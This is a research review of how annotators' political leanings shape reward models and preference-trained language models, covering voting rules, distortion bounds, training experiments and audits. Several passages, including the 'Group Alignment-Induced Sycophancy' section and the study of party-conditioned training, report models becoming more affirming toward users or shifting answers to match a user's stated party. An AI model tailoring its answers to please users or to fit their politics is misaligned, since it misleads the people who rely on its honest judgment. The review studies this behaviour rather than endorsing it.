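| 70% | 53.3% | +0.13 | 4 to 1 for the left |
| 80% | 58.6% | +0.35 | 32 to 1 for the left |

The weaker argument gets more votes once Democrats make up about 64% of the panel. This threshold depends on the size of the quality difference relative to the congeniality effect. If the right-leaning argument were better by more than 1.2 points, most Democrats would choose it too, and it would win whatever the panel's partisan makeup.

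A fairly small change in recruitment can therefore reverse what the model learns. Raising the panel's share of Democrats from 60% to 70% changes only about one choice in 20, but after ideal training the model switches from favouring the right-wing argument two to one to favouring the left-wing argument four to one.

### What a balanced panel achieves

If half the annotators come from each party and both parties favour their own side equally, the partisan biases cancel out. Two equally good arguments then get equal scores, and a better argument scores higher than a worse one.

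However, the quality signal shrinks. In the table, a true lead of 0.40 becomes 0.29 on the balanced panel, because a moderate difference in quality changes fewer choices when annotators already strongly prefer one side. If the congeniality effect were three points instead of 1.2, the same difference in quality would produce a lead of only 0.07. Majority voting can help because it amplifies any lead, including one that comes from quality. With three voters per pair, the lead of 0.29 would rise to 0.43.

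The cancellation also depends on both parties being equally partisan, because balancing them in effect treats the midpoint between them as neutral. As with ratings, it's impossible to tell from choices alone whether Democrats are more partisan or the left-wing argument is better. If Democrats favour the left argument by 1.6 points and Republicans favour the right one by 0.8, the left argument gets 57% of a balanced panel's choices whichever explanation is true. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough overlap between annotators' work, their choices show how much their biases towards a feature differ, but not whether a preference they share is a bias or a response to real quality.

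Pooling doesn't cancel preferences that both parties share. If Democrats and Republicans both give a longer or more carefully hedged argument an extra 0.4 points, the balanced panel rewards it as if it were 0.4 points better in quality. At β = 0.1, an ideal model would favour the longer argument by 17 to 1 over an equally good one for the other side. Since the argument's side no longer affects the reward, length and hedging account for a larger share of the remaining differences, and training is more likely to reinforce them.

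Even when a panel has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, one party can supply most of the labels on particular prompts. If annotators label responses to prompts they wrote themselves, their questions may reveal their politics, and most labels on left-leaning questions will come from Democrats. The reward model could then learn to favour left-wing arguments for left-leaning users and right-wing arguments for right-leaning ones. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained this way agree with users more than models trained on independent labels, but they did not test this.

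### More than two arguments

The reward model can match the pooled preference between two arguments exactly, but with three or more, its scores follow a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average chance that an annotator prefers a response to the others. Their result applies when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's party. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each response any score.

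Suppose 55% of annotators are Democrats and everyone chooses consistently among three arguments. Democrats rank a blunt left-wing argument first, a hedged left-wing argument second and a weak right-wing argument last. Republicans rank the hedged argument first, the weak right-wing one second and the blunt left-wing one last.

| Argument | Chance of beating the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
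| Blunt left | 55% against hedged left, 55% against weak right | 0.55 |
| Hedged left | 45% against blunt left, 100% against weak right | 0.725 |
| Weak right | 45% against blunt left, 0% against hedged left | 0.225 |

Although a narrow majority of annotators prefer the blunt argument to the hedged one, the hedged argument gets the highest score because it easily beats the weak right-wing argument. If the developer had left out the weak argument, the blunt one would have scored highest.

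Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the Democrats in this example falsely reported that they preferred the weak right-wing argument to the hedged one, the hedged argument's count would fall to 0.45 and the blunt one would win with 0.55. To do this deliberately, they would need some idea of how other annotators would vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the learned ranking with a ranking by average utility, which accounts for how strongly each person feels. The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Partisanship breaks the independence condition, because an annotator who rates one left-wing argument unusually high tends to rate other left-wing arguments unusually high too, and right-wing arguments lower.

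In the earlier example with unequal arguments, most choices on a panel with 65% Democrats favour the left argument. But Democrats prefer it by 0.8 points and Republicans prefer the right argument by 1.6, so the average score favours the right argument by 0.04. Counting choices and averaging scores give different winners whenever Democrats make up between about 64% and 67% of the panel.

The range would be wider if one group cared much more than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, aid for low-income students, but the minority who need the grants benefit greatly from seeing it. Training on pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility,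 even with unlimited data.

Average utility may be the wrong goal for judging arguments. A student who needs a grant has a good reason for her strong preference, but an annotator who hates the other side's conclusion isn't necessarily a better judge of the argument for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### One reward for two parties

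A single reward can't reproduce the preferences of two groups that disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, express this as a minimum distance between the pooled reward's parameters, φ, and the parameters that would fit group u alone, φ_u:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numerical features that describe a response. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features and that each group follows the Bradley–Terry model. The minimum distance grows as a group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the feedback. When the arguments are equally good, the pooled probability for the panel with 65% Democrats is 0.575, which is 0.175 from the Democrats' own probability and 0.325 from the Republicans'.

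Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to the trained language model and call it an impossibility result. A model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what would be best for a group with distinctive preferences. That is true of almost any compromise, including one from a balanced panel, and doesn't show that the compromise is bad. Even after learning a separate reward for each party, a developer who wants one model for everybody must still decide how to combine the rewards.

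A reward model can become much less accurate for a minority even when that minority is a third of the panel. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and trained a single reward model on their choices. With equal groups, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%, and at ten to one they were 72% and 42%. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had therefore occurred by two to one, a ratio close to that of the 65% panel in the gun example. The simulated groups weren't political parties, so the exact figures may not carry over.

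### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on pooled choices can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They assume that each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by a number, s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. Distortion is the highest average utility that any single model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

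(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 2 this is 1.31, and for s = 10 it is about 5.

In the proof, a small minority strongly prefers one response, and the majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50-50. The data then look as if nobody has a preference, even though one response has a much higher average utility than the rest.

The standard reward-model method and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Their distortion is at most the square of the minimum when there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, but it can grow exponentially with s when there is one. The exponential result relies on an unusual arrangement in which annotators mostly compare responses with one that the starting model almost never writes, so the scores are a poor guide to which of the model's usual responses people prefer. Gölz and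 colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

For political arguments, the size of the problem depends on how consistently annotators pick the argument they prefer. If annotators pick the favoured argument only 88% of the time even when their preference is strongest, s is 2, and the standard method's distortion without the distance limit is at most 1.72. The worse results apply to people who almost always choose the response they prefer.

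An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion in all these settings. It seeks a mixture of responses that no other allowed mixture would beat in annotators' pairwise choices. This protects average utility but not necessarily the minority. In the first gun example, where 57.5% of choices favour the left argument, Nash learning without a distance limit would produce that argument every time.

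All these limits apply to a model that treats every user alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally large groups with opposite tastes. Each group gives its favourite response a utility of 1 and the other response 0. Giving everyone the same mixture of the two responses yields an average utility of 0.5, whereas giving each group its favourite yields 1. The paper's method uses information about each user's groups, and extends the worst-case guarantee of Nash learning to every group the developer specifies in advance. Applying it to the two parties would require knowing each user's politics. It could also raise average utility by giving Democrats left-wing arguments and Republicans right-wing ones, regardless of which arguments were better.

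## Training experiments with feedback from different political groups

In theory, a language model trained on one party's preferences should move towards that party, but theory doesn't predict how far a real model will move. Researchers have begun to measure this by training copies of one model on feedback from different political groups and comparing the copies' answers. One experiment uses ratings of chatbot answers about gender, and two others use synthetic preferences based on opinion surveys. None of them uses Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of political arguments.

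### Liberal and conservative ratings of chatbot answers

Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings in total. To vary the answers, the researchers told the chatbot to write some as a Republican voter, some as a believer in patriarchy, and others with a focus on empathy or equality.

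Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, with 1.27 times the odds of giving a higher rating. For example, if liberals agreed half the time that an answer was emotionally aware, conservatives would agree about 56% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The two groups did not differ detectably on toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias.

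The analysis did not include a term for whether conservatives favoured the answers in a Republican voice and liberals favoured the answers about equality, so it can't detect a congeniality effect.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each new answer was emotionally aware. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average than those trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the original models.

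The models trained on the more generous group's ratings therefore scored lower. This can happen because DPO learns only from which response in each pair was rated higher. Suppose a strict annotator rates a warm, a middling and a cold answer 4, 3 and 1. An annotator who adds one point to each gives 5, 4 and 2, which leaves the order unchanged. But an annotator who adds two points gives 5, 5 and 3, because the scale stops at 5. The warm and middling answers now tie, so the model can't learn from this annotator that the warm one is better.

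Leniency could also weaken the signal without producing ties. If conservatives were generous mainly towards weak answers, their ratings would be closer together, and random variation would more often give the colder answer the higher rating.

Liberals and conservatives may instead have meant different things by emotional awareness, and the models may have learned both meanings equally well. The higher score would then show only that GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberals'. Two experts checked the AI judge on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but we still don't know whether conservative readers would agree with it less often than liberal ones. Asking both groups to rate both sets of answers would help settle the question.

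A difference in general ability is an unlikely explanation. Based on the published scores, the versions trained on liberals' ratings lost an average of 0.4 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, and the others lost 0.3.

The result also depends on a fairly small group of 208 conservatives, who could have supplied at most 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness. The seven models' agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but they all learned from the same people, and another 208 conservatives might have produced a different result. Nearly half of the participants lived in Germany, so the groups don't correspond to Democrats and Republicans.

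### Keeping or discarding disagreement

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement. They trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings without separating liberals from conservatives, then measured how far toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
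| Most common rating for each answer (majority vote) | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This choice affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men, which made a difference of 0.035 on the same measure.

The poor result for full agreement may be due to a lack of data. Annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement would have left about 260 of the 1,761. A lack of data can't fully explain the result for majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings.

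Majority voting probably did badly because there often was no majority. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, so they could easily all give different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting would then amount to picking one person's rating, and that method produced nearly the same result.

In the gun-law example, majority voting amplified a panel's political lean. The toxicity results are consistent with this, since three people choosing between two arguments always produce a majority. The results also show that the effect of an aggregation rule depends on the form of the labels. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree", toxicity fell less, by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

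### Simulated Democratic and Republican audiences

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger political contrast. It uses OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers given by each party's supporters. A language model wrote eight responses to each of 500 questions that divided the parties, and each response selected one of the survey's options.

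Synthetic users then supplied the preferences. Synthetic Democrats preferred responses with the survey answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected those with the least popular answer. Synthetic Republicans did the same with real Republicans' answers. One copy of the model was trained with DPO on preferences from a group that was 90% Democratic, and the other from a group that was 90% Republican.

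The researchers tested both copies of each model on 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. Averaged over five training runs per model, the copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12% for Mistral-7B and 21% for GPT-OSS-20B. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats relative to Republicans. If the direction were random, all five runs for a given model would come out this way about 3% of the time.

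To test whether the effect spread to other subjects, the researchers removed one issue area at a time from training and tested the models on it. The areas were foreign policy, economics and welfare, government and media, and culture and immigration. The Qwen copies still differed on 34% or 40% of questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the differences had the expected political direction. Mistral showed this transfer mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS also gave different answers in the excluded areas, but the political direction of the differences varied with the issue and the prompt.

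A political lean in the labels for one subject can therefore affect answers on another, at least in some models. The evidence is most limited for foreign policy, which had only eight test questions.

### How much of the divergence is political

Two copies of a model can give different answers even after training on the same kind of audience, because training involves random choices. The main experiment had no such pairs for comparison, so some of the 12% to 41% divergence could be due to chance. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the consistent political direction of the differences as their best evidence.

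The researchers came closest to a same-audience comparison in a smaller experiment on pooling, with a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They gradually replaced each copy's partisan audience with users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Users drawn from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

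With full pooling, the two copies learned from separate random samples of the same population and still disagreed on about six of the 160 questions. This suggests that chance produces about 4% disagreement for this model and training method, so most of the 31.9% disagreement between copies with separate audiences probably came from differences between the audiences.

The intermediate results are more relevant to ordinary annotator panels. If the whole population is evenly divided between the parties, 75% pooling roughly corresponds to one audience that is 60% Democratic and another that is 60% Republican. Even with this modest difference, divergence was 10%. But each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily change.

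In another part of the experiment, the researchers increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, and divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The pooling experiment also used 20 users per question. Without pooling, its settings were the same apart from the random draws, but divergence was 31.9% instead of 26.9%. The 6-point rise from 20 to 50 users is only slightly larger than this 5-point difference between runs, whereas the fall under pooling is several times larger.

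The difference between copies trained for opposing audiences depended heavily on how strongly the researchers trained them. Lighter training went through the data once instead of twice and changed the model a third as much at each step. Under it, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral.

Copies with the same audience diverged about this much under full pooling. The political difference was also similar. For each answer, the researchers subtracted its popularity among Republicans from its popularity among Democrats, then compared the two copies' averages. The gap calculated from their published figures is about 0.011 or 0.012 under lighter training and 0.009 under full pooling. The lighter training may therefore have had almost no political effect, despite the extreme audiences. The comparison is rough because the pooling experiment used a smaller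 model and stronger updates, which could have produced more chance differences.

The theoretical formula predicts a much larger effect. If 90% of users preferred one of two answers, ideal DPO with the same penalty (β = 0.1) would multiply the starting odds in its favour by 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion. Real training stopped so far short of this that doubling the passes through the data and tripling the step size made a large difference. So no one can predict the result from the politics of a company's annotators without also knowing how the company trains its models.

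Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's political answers without moving them left or right. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained versions of a model to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but the two sets of answers usually resembled each other and had no clear lean. A researcher who compared only one version with the original might have mistaken this side effect for the influence of coastal or Southern culture. Törnberg and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two trained copies with each other.

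Full pooling made the copies more alike, but not necessarily neutral. The researchers say it does not settle whose preferences should define the common target.

### Arguments selected for their conclusions

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on something closer to political arguments. They rewrote OpinionQA's survey questions as messages to a chatbot, then had a language model write two-to-five-sentence replies that each argued for one possible answer without hedging. In the Democratic training data, the preferred reply argued for Democrats' most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. The Republican data used the same questions, but the preferred reply argued for Republicans' most common answer.

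Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 28,170 pairs of Democratic data favoured Democrats' most common answer on 53% of new questions, up from 40% before training. Models trained on the same number of Republican pairs favoured Republicans' most common answer on 42%, up from 35%. These figures are averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the Democratic gain was larger in all four.

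Equal amounts of data from each party therefore didn't change the models equally. One possible reason is that the original models' answers were already closer to Democrats' answers, so training on Republican data had to counter that lean. Republicans may also disagree more among themselves on these questions, or prefer answers that are harder for a model to learn. Zhao and colleagues did not test these explanations. They suggest repeating the training with randomly formed groups to show how much a result depends on party rather than other properties of the data.

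On questions where the parties' most common answers differed, models trained on one party's data chose that party's answer 27 percentage points more often than models trained on the other party's data did. The training therefore did more than make models favour widely popular answers, because that would have affected both groups of models alike.

The models' behaviour also changed outside politics. The researchers gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A human check of 120 posts found only one that revealed its writer's politics. On a five-point scale, models trained on Democrats' answers were 0.26 to 0.34 points more affirming towards the writers than models trained on Republicans' answers.

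In one post, a man described leaving work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, then cutting short a lunch break after his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-trained model reassured him and blamed his employer, while a Republican-trained model stressed workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two parties' most common answers were opposite. Zhao and colleagues think such differences may reflect attitudes learned from the surveys more than a general tendency to agree with users. But similarity between a post and a training question doesn't prove that the question caused the reply.

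Nobody judged the quality of the arguments used to train these models. Each label depended only on the argument's conclusion, as if every annotator ignored quality and supported the party's most popular position. The researchers also trained each model only once per party. Agreement across four models makes a fluke less likely, but doesn't show how much the size of the effect would vary between training runs.

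### One model that treats the parties differently

A developer could also train a single model on both parties' feedback and have it adapt its answers to information about the user. In an exploratory experiment, Törnberg and colleagues mixed Democratic and Republican preferences equally and stated the user's party in every training example. They then asked the trained models the same questions for a Democratic user and a Republican user.

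Mistral's answer changed with the user's party on about 19% to 24% of new questions, usually enough to shift its average towards the party named. Qwen's changed on 3% or 4%, with almost no overall political shift, and GPT-OSS's results depended on the format of the prompt. When copies of each model had separate audiences, Mistral's had diverged the least and Qwen's the most, so a model that shows little of one kind of political change may show more of another. But the researchers trained each model only once, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

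Models can adapt to a user's politics without this training. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology predicted every model's political answers better than any other biographical detail it tested. The percentages for Mistral and Qwen may therefore partly reflect a tendency that existed before the training.

Preference data rarely include an annotator's party, so in ordinary training a model would have to learn this behaviour from indirect clues, such as the wording of prompts that annotators write.

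### A simulation of users and models

Törnberg and colleagues also asked what would happen if people chose chatbots that suited their politics and each chatbot then learned from its own users. They studied this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. The results follow from those rules and don't describe what has happened to real chatbots.

The simulation had 5,000 users and four chatbots, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users tended to choose chatbots close to their own position. After each round, a chatbot's position, z, changed as follows:

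new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from a chatbot's users, η is how strongly the chatbot follows that feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back towards the centre. The main simulation used η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. If the audience were always 90% Republican, with an average position of 0.32, the chatbot would eventually settle at about 0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 would bring it down to 0.16.

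Small initial differences between the chatbots grew because a chatbot slightly to the left attracted more left-wing users, whose feedback moved it further left. The divergence almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the chatbots, so that users' choices stayed the same but each chatbot's feedback no longer came specifically from its own users.

The researchers based the simulated users' behaviour on a separate experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10 percentage points in one task and 20 in another. These gaps are consistent with a wide range of values for how much people care about a chatbot's political fit, and the main simulation uses a value near the top of that range. It also assumes that chatbots learn about as fast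 as the models in the stronger training experiments. With other plausible values, the initial differences shrink instead of growing.

Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice the differences that partisan feedback produces and switch chatbots because of them. People might choose Grok or Claude for its brand or quality and pay little attention to a small change in its political answers.

### The missing experiment

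No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of argument quality and then measured how the model changed. Ali and colleagues used real people's ratings, but not of political arguments. The two studies based on OpinionQA used party preferences, but derived them from opinions on issues.

An earlier paper, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024), trained a model on about 100,000 comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates. Each prompt named a party, the preferred response was a comment by one of its candidates, and the rejected response was a comment on the same issue by a candidate from another party. The model learned to represent the parties' views more accurately. But the labels were based on who wrote each comment, not on ratings by the party's supporters, who might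 have considered some of their own candidates' comments weak.

Ratings of argument quality would probably give a weaker partisan signal than the simulated preferences did. In the 2025 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, a three-step difference in belief was associated with a difference of about 0.6 points in quality ratings. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are three steps apart on an issue, equally far from neutral, and read two equally good arguments for opposite sides. If one rating point equals one point of Bradley–Terry score, a Democrat would choose the Democratic argument about 65% of the time, and a Republican would choose it about 35% of the time. A panel that was 90% Democratic would choose it about 62% of the time. In a simulated audience with the same split, 90% of users would prefer the Democratic answer when the parties favoured opposite answers.

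That is a reward lead of about 0.5 points instead of 2.2, so a model might change much less than in the OpinionQA experiments, particularly under light training. But a company may train on far more data than these researchers did, and a small lean repeated across thousands of pairs could still have an effect.

To measure how annotators' politics affect a model, researchers could recruit Democrats and Republicans from the same source, have them judge the same pairs of arguments, and train separate sets of models on the Democrats' choices, the Republicans' choices, and both combined. They would also need to repeatedly split a mixed panel into random halves and train a model on each half, to find out how much two models differ even when their annotators have a similar mix of political views. Readers from both parties would then judge new arguments from the models without knowing which model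 wrote them.

Training some models only on same-side pairs would help to identify the cause, because the congeniality effect should largely cancel in those pairs. If the models still differed in which side they favoured, the parties would probably differ in the kinds of reasons they find convincing, and the models could have learned to associate those reasons with one side.

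## Audits of existing reward models and trained models

Auditors measure the political lean of a finished reward model or chatbot, then try to work out the cause. In a training experiment, by contrast, researchers know whose preferences they trained the model on and measure how it changes. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many audits, most of which found that leading models lean left on polarised topics. These findings alone do not show that annotators caused the lean, because audits examine only the finished model and auditors rarely know which party the annotators supported.

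### Reading opinions from a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models the Pew survey questions in OpinionQA and recorded each model's score for each possible answer. Elle then turned the scores into an opinion distribution, in which each answer's share is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all answers. For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

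Suppose a question about gun laws has four answers, running from much stricter to much looser, and a reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. A softmax converts these scores to shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Elle compares such shares with a group's real answers by measuring how much of one distribution would have to move, and by how many steps, to match the other. If Democrats split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the reward model's alignment is 0.84 with Democrats and 0.50 with Republicans, where 1 is a perfect match.

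How closely a reward model matched a group depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, the models' alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.83 for political parties and 0.69 for ideologies, though the survey has only four party categories and five ideological ones.

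The best-matched groups were Americans from the South and people with less formal education. People with low incomes also ranked well, while people with more extreme ideologies ranked poorly. If the reward models had simply absorbed the views of educated liberals, one would expect a different pattern. The method may explain part of the result, because a reward model that gives all answers similar scores has a nearly flat distribution, which fits a group with mixed opinions better than one that answers almost unanimously.

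Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different chatbots when used for reinforcement learning.

Elle also tried to shift the reward models by prompting them with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question and answer that revealed the group. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and most reward models matched the target group better without the prompt. A developer who lacks Republican annotators therefore can't expect to replace them by telling a reward model like these to judge as a Republican. Elle ran the models in 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

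### A left lean from training on facts

An earlier audit gives reason to doubt that a left-leaning reward model must have had left-leaning annotators. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

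The researchers then trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements, taken from sources such as science questions and claims about Wikipedia entries. They removed the few political examples, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the other three. They trained three sizes of model on each of the four datasets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average.

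The lean varied by topic. According to the published regression, left-leaning statements on climate change scored about 1.4 points higher in the reward models trained on preferences and 0.07 points higher in those trained on facts. On taxes, right-leaning statements scored slightly higher in both. Different reward models don't share a scale, so the larger figure for climate change doesn't prove that preference data added to the lean.

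Annotators' preferences between political arguments can't explain the lean in the models trained on facts, because the training data contained no such preferences. Fulay and colleagues also tested whether true statements and left-leaning statements shared superficial patterns of wording. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the lean on one dataset but not on the other three. One possible explanation is that left-leaning statements about climate change are more accurate, in which case a model trained to reward truth should score them higher. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for the left, even though the two sides' statements were similar in length and style.

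Fulay and colleagues left the source of the lean open. To investigate it, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained two reward models, one built from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They then used each model to score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

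The Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The language models they were built from already differed in this way. During training on one preference dataset, the gap narrowed for about a third of the run and then persisted. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

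Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences don't match the partisan divide, because each group ranked higher some values that psychologists associate with liberals and some that they associate with conservatives. If identical labels can produce reward models that rank values differently, an auditor can't infer the annotators' values from the scores alone.

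### Inside a model before and after preference training

Comparing a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, with its finished version shows what later training changed. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version, using 84 unfinished sentences on political and other subjects. The base model's completions often took a side, though not always the same one. They called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct version's completions described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

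Tam also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's activations that separated the parties. In pairs with one tweet from each party, the Republican tweet scored higher along this direction about 94% of the time. On the 84 prompts, the standard deviation of scores along this direction was 0.235 for the base model and 0.07 for the Instruct model.

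Next, Tam broke the activations down into thousands of features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. Five of them responded to partisan themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy for social justice. These five were sometimes active in the base model but inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. When Tam strengthened two of them, the base model wrote partisan text, while the Instruct model kept giving balanced descriptions.

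The Instruct model still had the partisan direction, however. Strengthening a feature moved its internal score as much as the base model's, and in Tam's earlier work a push along the whole direction made the Instruct model reverse its stance on some prompts. Tam concludes that training cut the connection between the model's partisan knowledge and its writing without removing the knowledge. "Cut" may be too strong, since the earlier push did change what the model wrote. Pushes along single partisan features moved the score by at most about 1.5 points, compared with 12 for an equally strong setting along the whole direction, so a larger push may be enough to change the Instruct model's writing.

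The Instruct model's scores clustered slightly on the Republican side, although its text didn't lean right. Tam traces much of this offset to the average position of congressional tweets. Tam traces some of it to a feature for formal, numbered lists, which Republican members used more often, so a score that looks partisan can reflect the format of the model's writing.

Balanced answers could have come from annotators, even if those annotators were not neutral. In the earlier Borda example, a hedged argument beat a blunt one because it was acceptable to both parties, so a divided panel could teach a model to hedge. Written instructions to stay balanced could have the same effect. Between the base and Instruct versions, Meta trained the model on example answers, selected its best drafts and applied DPO over several rounds. Tam's comparison measures the combined effect of these steps.

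Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, compared the same two versions of Llama and reached an apparently different result. On 12 questionnaires about ideology, the Instruct version was 11% more liberal on average. Without one questionnaire on sexism, where the difference was 95%, the average falls to about 3%. On four of the 12, the Instruct version was more conservative. The base model had strongly agreed with every sexism item, which might reflect a tendency to agree with statements in general as much as an ideology.

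The difference in test format also helps reconcile the two studies. A questionnaire makes a model pick an answer, whereas Tam's unfinished sentences let it present several views. A model could lean left on a questionnaire and still write balanced text when completing sentences.

### The politics of pretraining text

Language models learn from text before annotators compare their answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of this text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also classified the later training data for Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public.

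| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The Pythia row is relevant to the puzzle that Fulay and colleagues left unsolved, because they built their fact-trained reward models from smaller versions of Pythia. Those models may have learned political associations during pretraining, which training on facts then brought out. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment with a Pythia model pretrained on balanced text.

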